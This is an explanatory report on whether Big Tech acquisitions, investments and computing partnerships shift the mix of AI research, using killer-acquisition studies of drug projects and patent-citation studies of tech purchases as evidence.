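# How acquisitions and partnerships steer which AI research directions get pursued

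## The deals and the research at stake

When one company buys, funds or supplies another, the deal can change what researchers at both companies work on and how many of them there are. This matters in artificial intelligence (AI) because a few large technology companies have such ties to many of the laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Google owns DeepMind, Amazon holds a stake in Anthropic, and Microsoft holds one in OpenAI. Does the mix of research change when a few companies own, fund or supply so many of these laboratories, and how would anyone know?

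Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) mapped these ties widely in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 developers of AI models, they searched public documents dated from November 2022 to October 2026 and used a language model to extract who invests in, owns, supplies or works with whom. Among 3,677 companies with an established tie to another company, the best-connected tenth held about 80% of the ties, and about 85% in computing and hardware. Concentration dipped in 2023 and has mostly risen since. The map counts ties rather than money, so a small pilot project can count as much as a cloud contract worth billions. Starting from well-known developers also biases the search toward links around them.

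Marciniak (2026) writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* that universities' dependence on a few cloud providers may steer research towards topics that suit those providers' platforms. Blankertz, Rock and Shaxson (2025) make a similar suggestion in *Google's hidden empire* about start-ups that Google funds. Both claims are plausible, but neither work measures the effect, and concentrated ownership and supply alone do not show that research has changed course.

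### Direction and amount

Research direction means how a fixed amount of research effort is divided among lines of work, as distinct from how much effort there is. Suppose a laboratory employs 100 researchers and a new investor pays for 100 more. The table shows two possible results, using invented numbers.

| Line of work | Before the deal | After: same mix | After: new mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 70 (70%) | 140 (70%) | 170 (85%) |
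| Safety | 15 (15%) | 30 (15%) | 18 (9%) |
| Interpretability | 5 (5%) | 10 (5%) | 6 (3%) |
| Alternative architectures | 10 (10%) | 20 (10%) | 6 (3%) |
| Total | 100 | 200 | 200 |

If the mix stays the same, the amount of research doubles and its direction does not change. With the new mix, the laboratory has three more safety researchers than before, but safety's share of the work falls from 15% to 9%. Someone who counted only safety staff or papers would see an improvement.

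The number of people working on safety matters most if a given problem takes a fixed amount of work to solve, but the share of researchers working on safety matters more if every advance in capabilities creates new problems, because safety research then has to keep pace. A useful study of a deal therefore needs both figures.

### The four lines of research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems able to do more, for example by training a model to complete longer programming tasks without help. Safety research is meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to limit harm from them, for example by testing whether a model will deceive its evaluators. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs, for example by tracing which internal components it uses to add two numbers.

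An alternative architecture is a design for AI models or chips that departs from the dominant one. The dominant design is currently the transformer, run on graphics processors and similar chips. A transformer is a neural network that relates each piece of a text to the pieces around it. State-space models are one alternative. They read a text in sequence and keep a running summary of fixed size, so long texts take less computation to process.

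These categories overlap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly for safety, to give systems goals that are hard to write down, but it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people would pay for. Many laboratories treat interpretability as a branch of safety, though engineers can also use it to find faults in a product. A new architecture may also make models more capable.

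Some safety research also improves products. If an owner kept that work and dropped the rest, the number of papers labelled "safety" might barely change, so counting them could miss the cut.

### The forms of deal

In a full purchase, the buyer takes control of the whole company, including its staff, technology and legal entity, as Google did with DeepMind, a London laboratory, in January 2014. A full purchase made mainly to obtain staff is called an acquihire. AI laboratories have become buyers too. *OpenAI has acquired Orchestra Bio* (Mills, 2026) reports the purchase of a start-up whose software helps pharmaceutical companies manage drug development.

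A partnership leaves both companies separate but ties them through investment, computing supply, licences or access. In a minority investment, the investor buys some of the shares but does not take control. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, beginning with $1.25 billion for a minority stake. In a computing partnership, one company supplies the chips or cloud services that the other uses to train and run its models. OpenAI signed one with Amazon Web Services in November 2025, worth $38 billion over seven years. Many deals combine a minority investment with a computing partnership.

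In a licence-and-hire deal, which some writers call a reverse acquihire, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leaders without buying the company. Microsoft made such a deal with Inflection AI in March 2024. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) explains that these deals are attractive because control of the start-up's shares does not change hands, so the parties avoid the antitrust filing and waiting period that United States law requires for large mergers. The start-up remains a legal entity but usually loses the people who made it valuable.

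Sources classify the same deal differently. Meta's purchase of 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI in June 2025 was formally a minority investment, but Hutchinson groups it with the licence-and-hire deals, and the law firm Cooley calls it a kind of acquihire. Anyone counting deals has to decide how to classify such cases, and the choice can change the totals substantially.

### From purchases to investments

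Blankertz and colleagues counted deals by Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft in PitchBook, a commercial database of private companies. Each company made between 9 and 39 acquisitions in 2014 and no more than 5 in 2024. Google's acquisitions fell from 39 to 3 over that period, while its investments rose to a peak of 743 in 2022 and stayed above 600 a year afterwards.

In this data, an acquisition is a change of control, usually one that the companies themselves report as a merger. "Investment" is broader, covering minority stakes, grants, help in kind and places in accelerators, which offer young companies some mix of mentoring, office space and funding. Google for Startups, a support programme that often takes no shares, accounts for 57.8% of Google's investments between 2015 and 2024. Some of the rest comes from Google.org, the company's charitable arm. The peak of 743 therefore includes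 more than shareholdings, and most of the ties it covers give Google much less influence than ownership would.

Blankertz and colleagues point out that an accelerator lets its host learn what a start-up is working on and influence its business plan. Free cloud credits can also tie a start-up to one supplier.

The five companies also invested differently. Amazon's investments rose from 12 in 2014 to 227 in 2024. Microsoft's fell from an average of 186 a year in 2014–2016 to between 90 and 164 a year afterward, while Apple and Meta never reached 50 in a year.

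The series ends in 2024, and purchases have increased since. The American Economic Liberties Project's *Big Tech Merger Tracker*, which covers publicly disclosed deals, lists one purchase by Google in 2024, three in 2025 and three in 2026 up to November. For Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta together, the totals for the same periods are 4, 11 and 20. The last figure is slightly too high because it includes Apple's purchase of the rights to the television show *Severance*.

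The *Big Tech M&A Tracker*, from the Dutch research organisation SOMO, uses a broader definition. It includes purchases of at least 51% of a company's shares, some asset purchases, and licence-and-hire deals such as Google's with the coding start-up Windsurf. It also draws on the reports that the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required from the largest platforms since 2023. By this definition, Google made five acquisitions in 2024 and nine in 2025. Çavuş's *Big Tech's AI Shopping Spree* uses the tracker to report that combined acquisitions by the five companies fell from about 48 in 2019 to 13 in 2023, then rose to 19 in 2024 and at least 25 in 2025. Fifteen of those 25 targets worked in AI-related markets.

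PitchBook's more recent *Building, backing, and buying AI in 2026* (2026) suggests a weaker recovery. It counts 33 acquisitions by the five companies in 2017 and 12 in the part of 2026 it covers.

| Count | Companies | Earlier year | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blankertz and colleagues | Google | 39 (2014) | 3 | – | – |
| American Economic Liberties Project | Google | 39 (2014) | 1 | 3 | 3 (to November) |
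| SOMO | Google | – | 5 | 9 | – |
| American Economic Liberties Project | Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta | 63 (2014) | 4 | 11 | 20 (to November) |
| Çavuş | Those four and Microsoft | 48 (2019) | 19 | 25 or more | – |
| PitchBook | Those four and Microsoft | 33 (2017) | – | – | 12 (part of year) |

Three sources list one, three and five purchases by Google in 2024. Sources also date deals differently. SOMO places Google's purchase of the security company Wiz in 2025, when Google announced it, while the American Economic Liberties Project places it in 2026, when the deal closed. Despite these differences, the counts all show that purchases have partly recovered from a low point in 2023 and 2024 and remain well below the level of a decade ago.

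Purchases have become fewer but not necessarily smaller. Google bought Wiz for $32 billion, the most it has ever paid for a company, according to CRN's *The 10 Biggest Tech M&A Deals In 2026 (So Far)* (2026). The counts also cover only five companies, leaving out important buyers such as Nvidia, which announced a $12.9 billion bid for the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in August 2026.

Purchases by the largest technology companies have declined, but AI acquisitions across all buyers have multiplied. Using PitchBook data, the investor Tunguz counted 398 AI acquisitions with undisclosed prices in 2020 and 1,271 in 2025.

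The sums investors put into AI companies exceed the price of almost any acquisition. Lazarus (2026) reported in *February was the biggest month in venture history* that start-ups raised $189 billion worldwide in February 2026, and that 83% of it went to OpenAI, Anthropic and the driverless-car company Waymo. OpenAI's $110 billion was more than three times the price of Wiz. A study of research direction limited to full acquisitions would miss the deals that pay for much of the research.

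### What would have happened anyway

Showing that a deal changed research requires comparing what happened with what the same researchers would have done without the deal. This counterfactual is the hard part of the question because nobody can observe it. For example, a project that ends after a deal might have ended anyway.

Çavuş found that five of the 25 companies bought in 2025 had since ended some or all of their services. Without a comparison group, this finding can't show how many of the five would have done so if nobody had bought them. Start-ups close often, and founders whose company is struggling have good reason to sell it. If four of 25 similar start-ups that nobody bought had also closed services in the same period, the purchases would account for about one of the five closures. If none had, the purchases might account for all five.

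Fitbit, the maker of fitness trackers, raises the same problem. Its annual sales fell from 10.8 million devices in 2020 to 6.6 million in 2023, after Google bought it. Blankertz and colleagues suspect that Google let Fitbit decline while developing its own watch. The timing fits, but Fitbit also faced competition from Apple's watch and might have lost customers even if it had stayed independent.

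Choosing a comparison group is difficult because buyers do not pick companies at random. If they tend to buy failing start-ups, a comparison with start-ups that were not bought will exaggerate the harm. If they tend to buy the most promising ones, an average rate of closure after purchase could hide harm, since those companies should have done better than average. Whether a service continues is also a poor guide to whether the research behind it does. The staff may carry on the same work inside the buyer after the service closes, or the service may continue after the exploratory research has stopped.

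The effect of partnerships on research is even harder to judge. Without Amazon's money, Anthropic might have found another investor on similar terms, or it might have stayed smaller and divided its effort differently. Few leading laboratories lack such ties, so there is little to compare Anthropic with. The success of ChatGPT, released in November 2022, also raised the commercial value of language models for every laboratory, with or without a large partner, shortly before many of these deals.

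### Five mechanisms

A deal's effect on research is easier to find once one knows how the deal could produce it. There are five main mechanisms, and a single deal can trigger several.

- A buyer can end a project that would compete with one of its own, an effect that economists have measured most carefully in drug development.
- A deal can change what research pays, so that a laboratory shifts effort towards work that its new owner or partner can sell.
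- Founders who hope to sell their start-up can choose projects that a likely buyer will want, long before any deal takes place.
- Researchers who move to the buyer can take up its projects and leave their old line of work without the people who understood it.
- A supplier of computing power or model access can set terms that make some experiments cheap and others costly or impossible.

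## Why buyers end projects that compete with their own

A company with a profitable product could lose sales if a start-up develops a competing one. It can avoid the loss by buying the start-up and ending the project, which economists call a killer acquisition. Killer acquisitions are easier to detect in the drug industry than elsewhere because databases track individual drug research projects even after they change owners.

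*Killer Acquisitions* (Cunningham, Ederer and Ma, 2021), the main study of the subject, opens with the drug company Questcor. In the early 2000s Questcor had a monopoly in one class of hormone drugs with Acthar, which treats infantile spasms and other rare, serious conditions. Development of a synthetic competitor, Synacthen, for the US market began in the mid-2000s. Questcor bought the US development rights in 2013 but did not develop the drug. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US competition authority, argued in a complaint that Questcor had "thwarted a nascent challenge to its Acthar monopoly".

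In slides with the same title, Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020) quote another FTC charge, that Questcor had prevented another bidder from trying to develop Synacthen. Without the purchase, then, another company might have developed the drug, though the drug could still have failed.

### The model

The model has three stages. First, an incumbent (a company that already sells a product) decides whether to buy a start-up with one unfinished project. Whoever owns the project then decides whether to pay for its development. Finally, the project succeeds or fails, and the companies compete for customers. The example below uses invented numbers.

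| Outcome | Incumbent earns | Start-up earns |
|---|---|---|
| No new drug | 100 | 0 |
| New drug, separate owners | 40 | 40 |
| New drug, incumbent owns both | 110 | – |

Development costs 15 and succeeds half the time. An abandoned project is worth nothing.

The start-up earns nothing unless it succeeds, so success is worth 40 to it. Half of 40 is 20, which is more than the cost of 15, so the start-up continues. An incumbent that owned the project would already be earning 100, and success would raise that only to 110. Half of the extra 10 is 5, which is less than 15, so the incumbent would stop. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this replacement effect in 1962. A firm with a profitable product gains less from a new one because the new one takes sales from the old.

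The incumbent also has a reason to buy the start-up. If the start-up stays independent, the incumbent has an even chance of earning 40 or 100, which averages 70. Buying the start-up and ending its project secures the full 100, so the incumbent can pay up to 30 without losing money on the deal. The start-up expects to make 5 by continuing (20 minus 15) and will accept anything above that, so any price between 5 and 30 benefits both companies. Patients get no new drug and keep paying a monopoly price for the old one.

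More generally, let ΔE be the extra profit the start-up earns if the project succeeds, and ΔA the extra profit an incumbent would earn from that success if it owned the project. Let ρE and ρA be their respective chances of success, k the cost of development, and L the value of the project if its owner abandons it.

- The start-up continues if ρE × ΔE − k ≥ L.
- The incumbent continues if ρA × ΔA − k ≥ L.

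When the two products are substitutes, the start-up's gain from successful development (ΔE) is larger than the incumbent's (ΔA). If the two owners are equally good at development, a killer acquisition can happen only when the project's cost is intermediate, between 5 and 20 in the example. Either owner would develop a cheaper project, and neither would develop a more expensive one. An incumbent with more experience may be more likely to succeed than the start-up, and this can outweigh the replacement effect. It would not do so here, because even an incumbent certain of success would gain only 10 from a project that costs 15.

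Other bidders may not save the project. A company with no competing product would value it at 5, as the start-up does, so it could not outbid an incumbent willing to pay 30. If several incumbents could buy the start-up, each would prefer that another pay, since they all benefit when a future rival disappears. Cunningham and colleagues show that the buyer who ends the project will be the one whose product most resembles it.

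### Competition, patents and complements

The motive to end a competing project weakens when the incumbent has less to protect. Suppose the incumbent is one of several sellers and earns 40. A successful new drug would take customers from all of them, leaving the incumbent with 36 and earning the start-up 36. One owner of both drugs would earn 73, so success would add 33. With a 50% chance of success, continuing is worth 16.5 on average, which is more than the 15 it costs, so the owner continues. Buying the start-up to stop the project would save the incumbent only 2 on average, but the start-up would want at least 3, its expected profit from continuing alone.

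A patent close to expiry has a similar effect. Once the patent on the old drug runs out, other manufacturers can sell identical copies, and in the model the old drug's profit falls to zero. The new drug then has no profit to replace, so the incumbent gains as much from developing it as the start-up would. The more years the old patent has left, the more profit the incumbent protects by ending the new project.

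The result reverses if the new product makes the old one more valuable. Cunningham and colleagues concentrate on substitutes, but the same arithmetic works for complements, which are products that raise demand for each other. If a successful new product would earn 40 and add 20 to the profit on the old one, the incumbent that earns 100 would earn 160 by owning both. The expected gain is 30 and development costs 15, so the buyer continues. If development cost 25, the start-up would give up because it expects only 20, but the buyer would still continue. The same owner can therefore end one line of research and continue another that a start-up would drop, depending on how each affects what it already sells.

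### Evidence from 16,000 drug projects

Cunningham and colleagues tested the model on 16,015 drug projects that 4,637 companies began between 1989 and 2010. About 22% of the projects came from companies that another company later bought.

"Killer Acquisitions", a study of drug company purchases, counted a purchase as overlapping only if the buyer had a drug or project in the same therapeutic class (the condition treated, such as high blood pressure) and with the same mechanism of action (how the drug acts on the body, such as by blocking calcium channels). The definition is narrow because two drugs that treat the same disease in different ways can be complements, since doctors may prescribe them together or give them to different patients. By this definition, nearly a quarter of the purchased projects overlapped with something the buyer had.

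For each project in each year, the data record whether anything happened to advance the drug, such as a patent application or a new trial. Companies announced the end of only 14% of the projects, so the researchers treated a lack of activity as a sign that a project had stopped.

They then used a form of difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change over the same period in a similar group. They compared how development changed after overlapping purchases with how it changed after other purchases, and used projects that nobody bought as a further baseline. They adjusted for the drug's age, class and mechanism, and for each project's lasting characteristics. In the three years before a purchase, overlapping and non-overlapping projects had developed at similar rates.

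| Projects | Chance of development activity in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody bought the company | 19.9% |
| Buyer had no overlapping drug | 17.5% |
| Buyer had an overlapping drug | 13.4% |

The study's best-known result is that acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own were 23.4% less likely to continue than other acquired projects (13.4% continued, compared with 17.5%). This does not mean that buyers ended 23.4% of the projects they bought. Compared with projects that nobody bought, the overlapping projects were about a third less likely to continue.

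To estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions, Cunningham and colleagues assumed that buyers always stop the project in some overlapping purchases, and that in the rest development continues at the normal rate of 17.5%. Overlapping projects continue at an average rate of 13.4%, so 23.4% of overlapping purchases would have to be killer acquisitions. Overlapping purchases make up 22.7% of the total, so killer acquisitions would be 5.3% of all acquisitions. Using 19.9% as the normal rate raises the estimate to 7.4%. These estimates imply between 46 and 63 killer acquisitions a year.

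The researchers call these estimates a lower bound, partly because buyers with overlapping drugs should be more likely to continue a project in a drug class they know well, which would hide some of the effect. However, they attribute the whole gap to buyers deliberately ending projects, so the true number could be lower if anything else contributed.

The evidence for the other predictions is mixed. In drug classes with few competing products, development fell by 6.5 percentage points, or 36%, after an overlapping purchase compared with other purchases. It did not fall significantly where competition was stronger, but the difference between the two settings is only weakly significant. Buyers whose own patents were within five years of expiry were more likely to continue development, but this result comes from a small sample and depends on how the calculation adjusts for a drug's age.

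Overlap also made a purchase more likely, as the model predicts. The effect was about two-thirds smaller when the researchers compared actual buyers with companies of similar size instead of companies picked at random. Large companies have more projects and so overlap with more targets, which probably explains part of the original result.

Some buyers may also have tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny. Companies must report a merger to US regulators only if its value exceeds a threshold, which for most drug deals was $200 million in 2000 and has since risen with the size of the economy. Deals involving projects that overlapped with the buyer's own clustered just below the threshold, while other deals did not. Among projects in deals up to 5% below it, 1.8% reached the market, compared with 9.1% in deals up to 5% above. These percentages could come from one launch in 56 projects and six in 66,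 so the gap may depend on a handful of drugs. The researchers found no significant gap around an arbitrary value of $150 million, which suggests that a small difference in price does not by itself predict success.

### Other reasons to stop a project

A buyer that acquires several projects at once might keep the best and drop the others, starting with those that duplicate its own work. Cunningham and colleagues therefore looked separately at companies that had only one drug project when they were bought. Development fell more in this group than among purchased projects in general, so choosing among a target's projects cannot explain the result. Even after this test, buyers could still be choosing between the target's drug and their own.

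The buyer might instead want to use the start-up's technology in other projects. If so, the buyer's later drugs should resemble the one it bought. The researchers compared the chemical structure of each purchased drug with those of drugs the buyer began in the five years before and after the purchase, and found almost no change in similarity. Buyers also did not cite the purchased projects' patents more often after the purchase.

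The researchers also tested whether buyers wanted the staff, using patent records to follow inventors who had worked for the purchased companies. Only 22% moved to the buyer. Those who did averaged 4.57 patents in the five years before the purchase and 3.16 in the five years after, a drop of about 30%. Inventors who went elsewhere saw a drop of less than 10%. This is hard to reconcile with a plan to put talented people to better use, although the researchers could not tell from the records which inventors had worked on the projects that ended.

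The evidence also doesn't suggest that buyers with overlapping projects pick up failing companies cheaply to salvage what is left. Development did not appear to slow before the purchase, and prices did not appear low, though the price comparison covers only deals with a disclosed value.

Together these tests provide strong evidence that something about overlap itself leads buyers to end projects. They provide less evidence about where the money went afterwards. The chemical evidence suggests only that it did not go into similar drugs. If a buyer ends one drug project and spends the savings on a different drug, the amount of research stays the same, but its direction shifts away from substitutes for what the buyer sells.

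### The European Commission's study

Many ties between AI companies are partnerships, which the 2021 study does not test. *Ex-post evaluation* (Buccirossi, Marrazzo and colleagues, 2024), which the consultancy Lear led for the European Commission, covers licences, research agreements and joint ventures as well as acquisitions.

The researchers began with 6,315 drug-industry deals from 2014 to 2018 and identified the drugs involved in 3,193 of them. In 240 of these, the deal brought together drugs that treated the same condition in a similar way. The researchers then used trial registries to see which of these drugs a company stopped developing. A drug counted as discontinued if the registry recorded the end of its trials, or if it showed no activity for at least two years and did not resume. Redirecting a drug to a different disease could also count.

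In 183 of the 240 deals, at least one overlapping project ended. Many of those projects might have ended without a deal, because earlier research that Cunningham and colleagues cite implies that more than 80% of drug projects end before reaching the market. After Buccirossi and colleagues set aside cases with an apparent technical or clinical reason, such as a trial that could not recruit enough patients, 92 deals remained.

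| Type of deal | Overlapping deals | Any project ended | No clear technical reason | Share of overlapping deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mergers and acquisitions | 35 | 28 | 19 | 54% |
| Licences | 99 | 72 | 27 | 27% |
| Research agreements | 87 | 69 | 37 | 43% |
| Asset purchases | 12 | 9 | 4 | 33% |
| Other | 7 | 5 | 5 | 71% |
| All | 240 | 183 | 92 | 38% |

Accounts of the study sometimes give 92 deals and sometimes 89. The 92 deals contain 500 separate discontinuations, because a single deal can bring together many pairs of drugs. The researchers examined about 55% of the 92 deals by hand, reading company reports, trial results and the trade press. They ruled out three, for reasons such as finding that a supposedly abandoned drug was still in development. They did not individually examine roughly 40 of the remaining 89.

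The 89 deals deserve a closer look, but the study did not establish that any of them was a killer acquisition. They make up 37% of the 240 overlapping deals but less than 3% of the 3,193 deals with usable information. The law firm Paul, Weiss mistakenly applied the 37% to all drug-industry transactions in *Overview of the Lear Report and the DG-Comp Workshop* (2025).

Members of both research teams discussed the findings at the European Commission's *Online expert workshop* (2025). *The Dark Side of the Moon*, by another law firm, Freshfields, reports that Commission officials conceded there that the study had found no actual killer acquisitions, but still considered detecting them a priority. At the time, the Commission was investigating the animal-health company Zoetis over claims that it had ended work on a potential alternative product it acquired in 2017.

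The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group of similar projects outside any deal. Some of the 92 deals probably contain projects that would have ended anyway, for reasons the companies never published. The study could also miss real cases because it lacks information on nearly half the deals and on projects that have not reached clinical trials, and it does not count delays.

The 2024 study's figures for acquisitions nonetheless come close to those of the 2021 study. Buccirossi and colleagues found that 13.6% of the overlapping drugs that buyers acquired were discontinued without a clear reason, or 15.3% when they counted each disease separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that overlapping projects were 14.9 percentage points more likely than other purchased projects to stop immediately and for good. As a share of all acquisitions, the figures are 3.8% and 3.4%. The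 match is encouraging but may be partly luck, since the 2024 figures are simple shares, while the 14.9 points are a difference from a comparison group. Buccirossi and colleagues caution against a full comparison.

The evidence on research agreements is weaker. Their share in the table, 43%, is not far below that of acquisitions, but the public record rarely shows who received the right to develop or sell the resulting drug. A company that has no control over its partner's project has little opportunity to end it.

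The report also describes a case involving a minority stake. In 2017 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought the drug company Actelion and took a stake in Idorsia, a new company that received Actelion's insomnia drug. J&J was already developing a similar drug with a partner, Minerva. The Commission feared that J&J could use its influence over Idorsia to weaken one of the two projects, and approved the deal only after J&J agreed to limit its stake and its say in Idorsia's decisions.

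According to Paul, Weiss, Minerva later withdrew, and J&J redirected the drug it had shared with Minerva from insomnia to depression with insomnia symptoms. Buccirossi and colleagues could not rule out technical reasons for the change but thought stricter conditions would have given the insomnia project a better chance. A simple count of surviving drugs would not have shown this change, because research on the drug continued.

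### How much the drug evidence proves

*"Killer Acquisitions" in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, an analysis by the consultancy Economists Incorporated, calls the 2021 evidence "suggestive, but not definitive". One objection is that buyers may be choosing the best projects, but the results for companies with a single drug answer much of this. It is harder to dismiss the objection that, because most drug projects fail, nobody knows how many of the ended ones would have become medicines.

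Cunningham and colleagues estimate that if overlapping projects developed at the same rate as projects nobody bought, about 13 more would continue each year. With a failure rate of 80%, that would mean two or three more drugs. Even this small number could matter to patients in a drug class with a single seller.

Al-Chanati, Cattivelli and colleagues (2025), of the consultancy Cornerstone Research, seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *An empirical study of the impact of mergers and acquisitions on pharmaceutical innovation*. They found that drug projects were more likely to reach the market if another company had bought the firm that started them. Projects from small firms also did better with a large buyer than with a small one, perhaps because large companies can pay for late-stage trials and know how to win approval.

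The two findings are compatible. Al-Chanati and colleagues' main comparison covers all acquisitions, most of which involve no close overlap, so a benefit in the majority could hide harm in the rest. Purchased projects would also succeed more often even if the purchase had no effect, because buyers tend to choose promising projects and a project has to survive long enough to be bought. The researchers describe their main result as an association and offer the large buyer's resources as one possible cause.

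In *"Killer Acquisitions" Reexamined* (2024), the law professor Jonathan Barnett argues that regulators have built a broad policy on ambiguous evidence from a small portion of drug acquisitions. He points out that sales to other companies made up 92% of the successful exits of US venture-backed start-ups between 2004 and 2019, so blocking such sales could discourage investment. Venture investment in US start-ups also grew from about $23 billion to $133 billion a year between 2005 and 2019, when large technology companies were supposedly suppressing competition.

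Barnett is right that evidence from one industry cannot settle the question for others. But growth in investment reflects the amount of research, and it can continue while start-ups that threaten an incumbent's main product disappear. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the prospect of a sale may lead to more projects, but add that it may also steer founders towards near-copies of existing drugs.

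### What carries over to AI

The AI industry meets some of the market conditions required for killer acquisitions, but almost none of the data requirements for detecting them.

| Condition | Drug development | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing costs a lot and may fail | Yes | Yes for large models and new chips, less so for much safety and interpretability research |
| The project would take sales from the buyer | In overlapping deals | Likely for some chips, models and applications |
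| The buyer faces few competitors | In some drug classes | More true of advanced chips than of language models |
| Owning the project keeps others from pursuing it | Yes, through patents | Only partly, since researchers can leave and many methods are public |
| The buyer's profit has a known end date | Yes, when the patent expires | No |
| A public record follows each project | Yes | No |
| Outsiders can measure overlap cleanly | Yes, by class and mechanism | No |

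AI has no patent cliff, the sudden loss of profit when a drug's patent expires. This removes a useful test, because nobody can compare AI buyers whose protection is about to end with those whose protection has years to run. It also changes the buyer's motive, because newer models continually take sales from older ones and the profit protected by ending one project may not last long. A dominant chip supplier or cloud platform may have more to gain, because its profits may last longer.

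Stopping a project also achieves less when other people can restart it. A competitor cannot freely copy a patented drug, but an AI researcher who leaves the buyer can often pursue the same general idea elsewhere. But a project that needs a great deal of computing power may be hard to restart without another wealthy backer.

A buyer may close an AI start-up's product after a deal because it wanted the staff for other work. This explanation is much more likely in AI than in drugs. Most inventors did not follow their project to the drug company that bought it, whereas many AI deals are made mainly to hire researchers. Licence-and-hire deals also avoid the notification rules without needing a low price, so looking for deals bunched below the notification threshold would be a poor way to find killer acquisitions in AI.

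The model's predictions depend on the type of AI research. A new chip design that could replace the buyer's own is a substitute, like the drug Synacthen, so the buyer is more likely to end it after the purchase. Interpretability tools that help engineers find faults in an AI system are closer to a complement, so the buyer has a reason to continue them. A safety method could be either, depending on whether it makes the buyer's product easier to sell or delays its release.

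Cunningham and colleagues expect technology companies to be harder to study because patent protection is weaker, keeping staff is important, and data is scarce. Without a record of these companies' projects, economists have mostly studied their patents, which show only the work a company chose to patent.

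## What happens to technology bought by large technology companies

Most of the start-ups that large technology companies buy own no patents. *Digital (Killer?) Acquisitions* (Ederer, Seibel and Simcoe, 2025) covers 1,190 purchases of start-ups by Amazon, Apple, Cisco, Facebook, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Qualcomm. About a third of the targets had applied for a patent before the deal. The share ranged from 17% for Facebook to 70% for the chip designer Qualcomm. The median price was $259 million for targets with patents and $100 million for those without. Studies based on patents therefore cover a minority of deals, and mostly the more expensive ones.

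Tracking products instead of patents would cover more deals, but a buyer can discontinue a product while the research behind it continues. De Barsy and Gautier (2024), in *Big Tech Acquisitions and Innovation*, cite three earlier studies in which buyers discontinued between 50% and 60% of the products or apps they acquired. Patents make the research easier to track, because inventors who build on a patented technology have to cite the patent.

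### Patenting in the fields where companies buy

Ederer and colleagues first looked at patent classes, the categories patent offices use to group similar inventions. They counted the applications that anyone filed each year in each of 1,289 classes in physics and electricity. The eight companies had bought start-ups with patents in 303 of these classes.

In the year before the first purchase, patenting grew by 9% in the classes where the companies bought start-ups and shrank by 3% elsewhere, so a simple comparison between the two groups would be misleading. The researchers therefore matched 275 of the classes where the companies had bought start-ups with others of similar size and growth where none of the eight had.

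After this matching, patenting in classes with more than one purchase rose by about 40% relative to the matched classes after the first purchase. Patenting did not change significantly in classes with only one purchase, and it did not rise after the last purchase in a class.

These results do not show that purchases cause research to grow, because companies are likely to keep buying in fields that keep growing. Sorting classes by their later purchases therefore also separates growing fields from stagnant ones. In a June 2025 draft, Ederer and colleagues wrote that acquisitions "reinforce rather than reverse innovation trends". In their September version, they concluded more cautiously that acquisitions respond to those trends.

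Patent classes are also too large for their application counts to show whether one start-up's research ended. The classes in which the companies made acquisitions received an average of 256 applications a year, while the start-ups with patents that Google bought held about 13 each in total.

### Citations to acquired patents

In the second part of the study, Ederer and colleagues compared citations to individual acquired patents with citations to other patents in the same classes, adjusting for each patent's age and lasting characteristics. After a purchase, acquired patents gained 1.13 citations a year, a large increase since the average patent in the sample received 0.80. The gain was 0.85 without the buyer's own citations, so about three-quarters of it came from other organisations.

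The gain shrank to 0.43 citations a year, compared with an average of 0.48, when the researchers grouped patents that cover the same invention. The gain did not depend much on the comparison group. It was 1.16 compared with all patents in physics and electricity, and 0.88 compared with the buyer's other patents.

Buyers might choose patents that are about to become important. Citations to the acquired patents started rising before the purchase when Ederer and colleagues dated each citation by the citing patent's application, but this early rise disappeared for the three years before the deal when they used the grant date. Applicants and examiners can add citations while an application is pending, so some of the apparent early rise may have come after the purchase. The researchers think this supports a causal effect, but they accept that a sceptic could still attribute part of the gain to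 buyers' choice of patents.

Citations rose less where more of the start-up's staff stayed with the buyer. On average, 45% were still there after three years, and at that level the gain was about 0.9 citations a year. Where 85% stayed, the gain was about 0.3 lower. The researchers suggest that people who leave carry the technology to other companies. That is plausible, but the estimate is only weakly significant in their stricter model and counts citations from everyone, including the buyer. Showing that departing staff spread the technology would require tracing citations to their new employers.

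### Whether the buyer develops the technology

De Barsy and Gautier studied the buyer's citations of the patents it acquired, which they treat as a sign of how much effort it puts into developing the technology. They began with 859 purchases by Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft between 1996 and 2021. In 252 of these, the target had filed patents before the deal. The main analysis covers 541 patents from 80 companies, which they could follow from nine months before the purchase to three years after it. For comparison, they used about 70,000 patents that the five buyers had cited but never acquired, and gave each a simulated purchase date.

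The buyer cited the acquired patents 35% more after the purchase, or 48% more relative to the comparison patents. Its citations climbed to more than 50% above their level at the time of purchase, then began to fall after about 18 months. Citations by other companies continued to rise for two and a half years, which suggests that the technology still had room for improvement when the buyer's interest declined.

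Even the early rise in citations may not reflect new work. Research takes time to produce a patent application, so some of the citations soon after a deal probably come from projects the buyer had already begun. De Barsy and Gautier suggest that a buyer may first try to build its own version of a start-up's technology. Once it owns the original, it no longer faces that competitor and has less reason to continue developing its own version.

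This explanation resembles the replacement effect in the drug study, and one result supports it. The decline appeared mainly in the buyer's core fields, while the early rise came mainly from other fields. But this test is much weaker than the one for drugs.

- The researchers divided all technology into 131 fields and called a field core if the buyer held at least 1% of that year's patents in it. Two technologies in the same field need not compete at all.
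- The difference between core and other fields was not significant in any single quarter.
- In a much larger sample, covering about 4,100 patents from 143 companies, 88% of the patents Microsoft acquired counted as core, compared with 27% of Google's and 10% of Amazon's. Part of the contrast may therefore be between Microsoft and the other buyers.
- The sample includes only patents that the buyer cited at least once during the study period. It leaves out any technology that the buyer ignored completely, which is where the clearest killer acquisitions would be.

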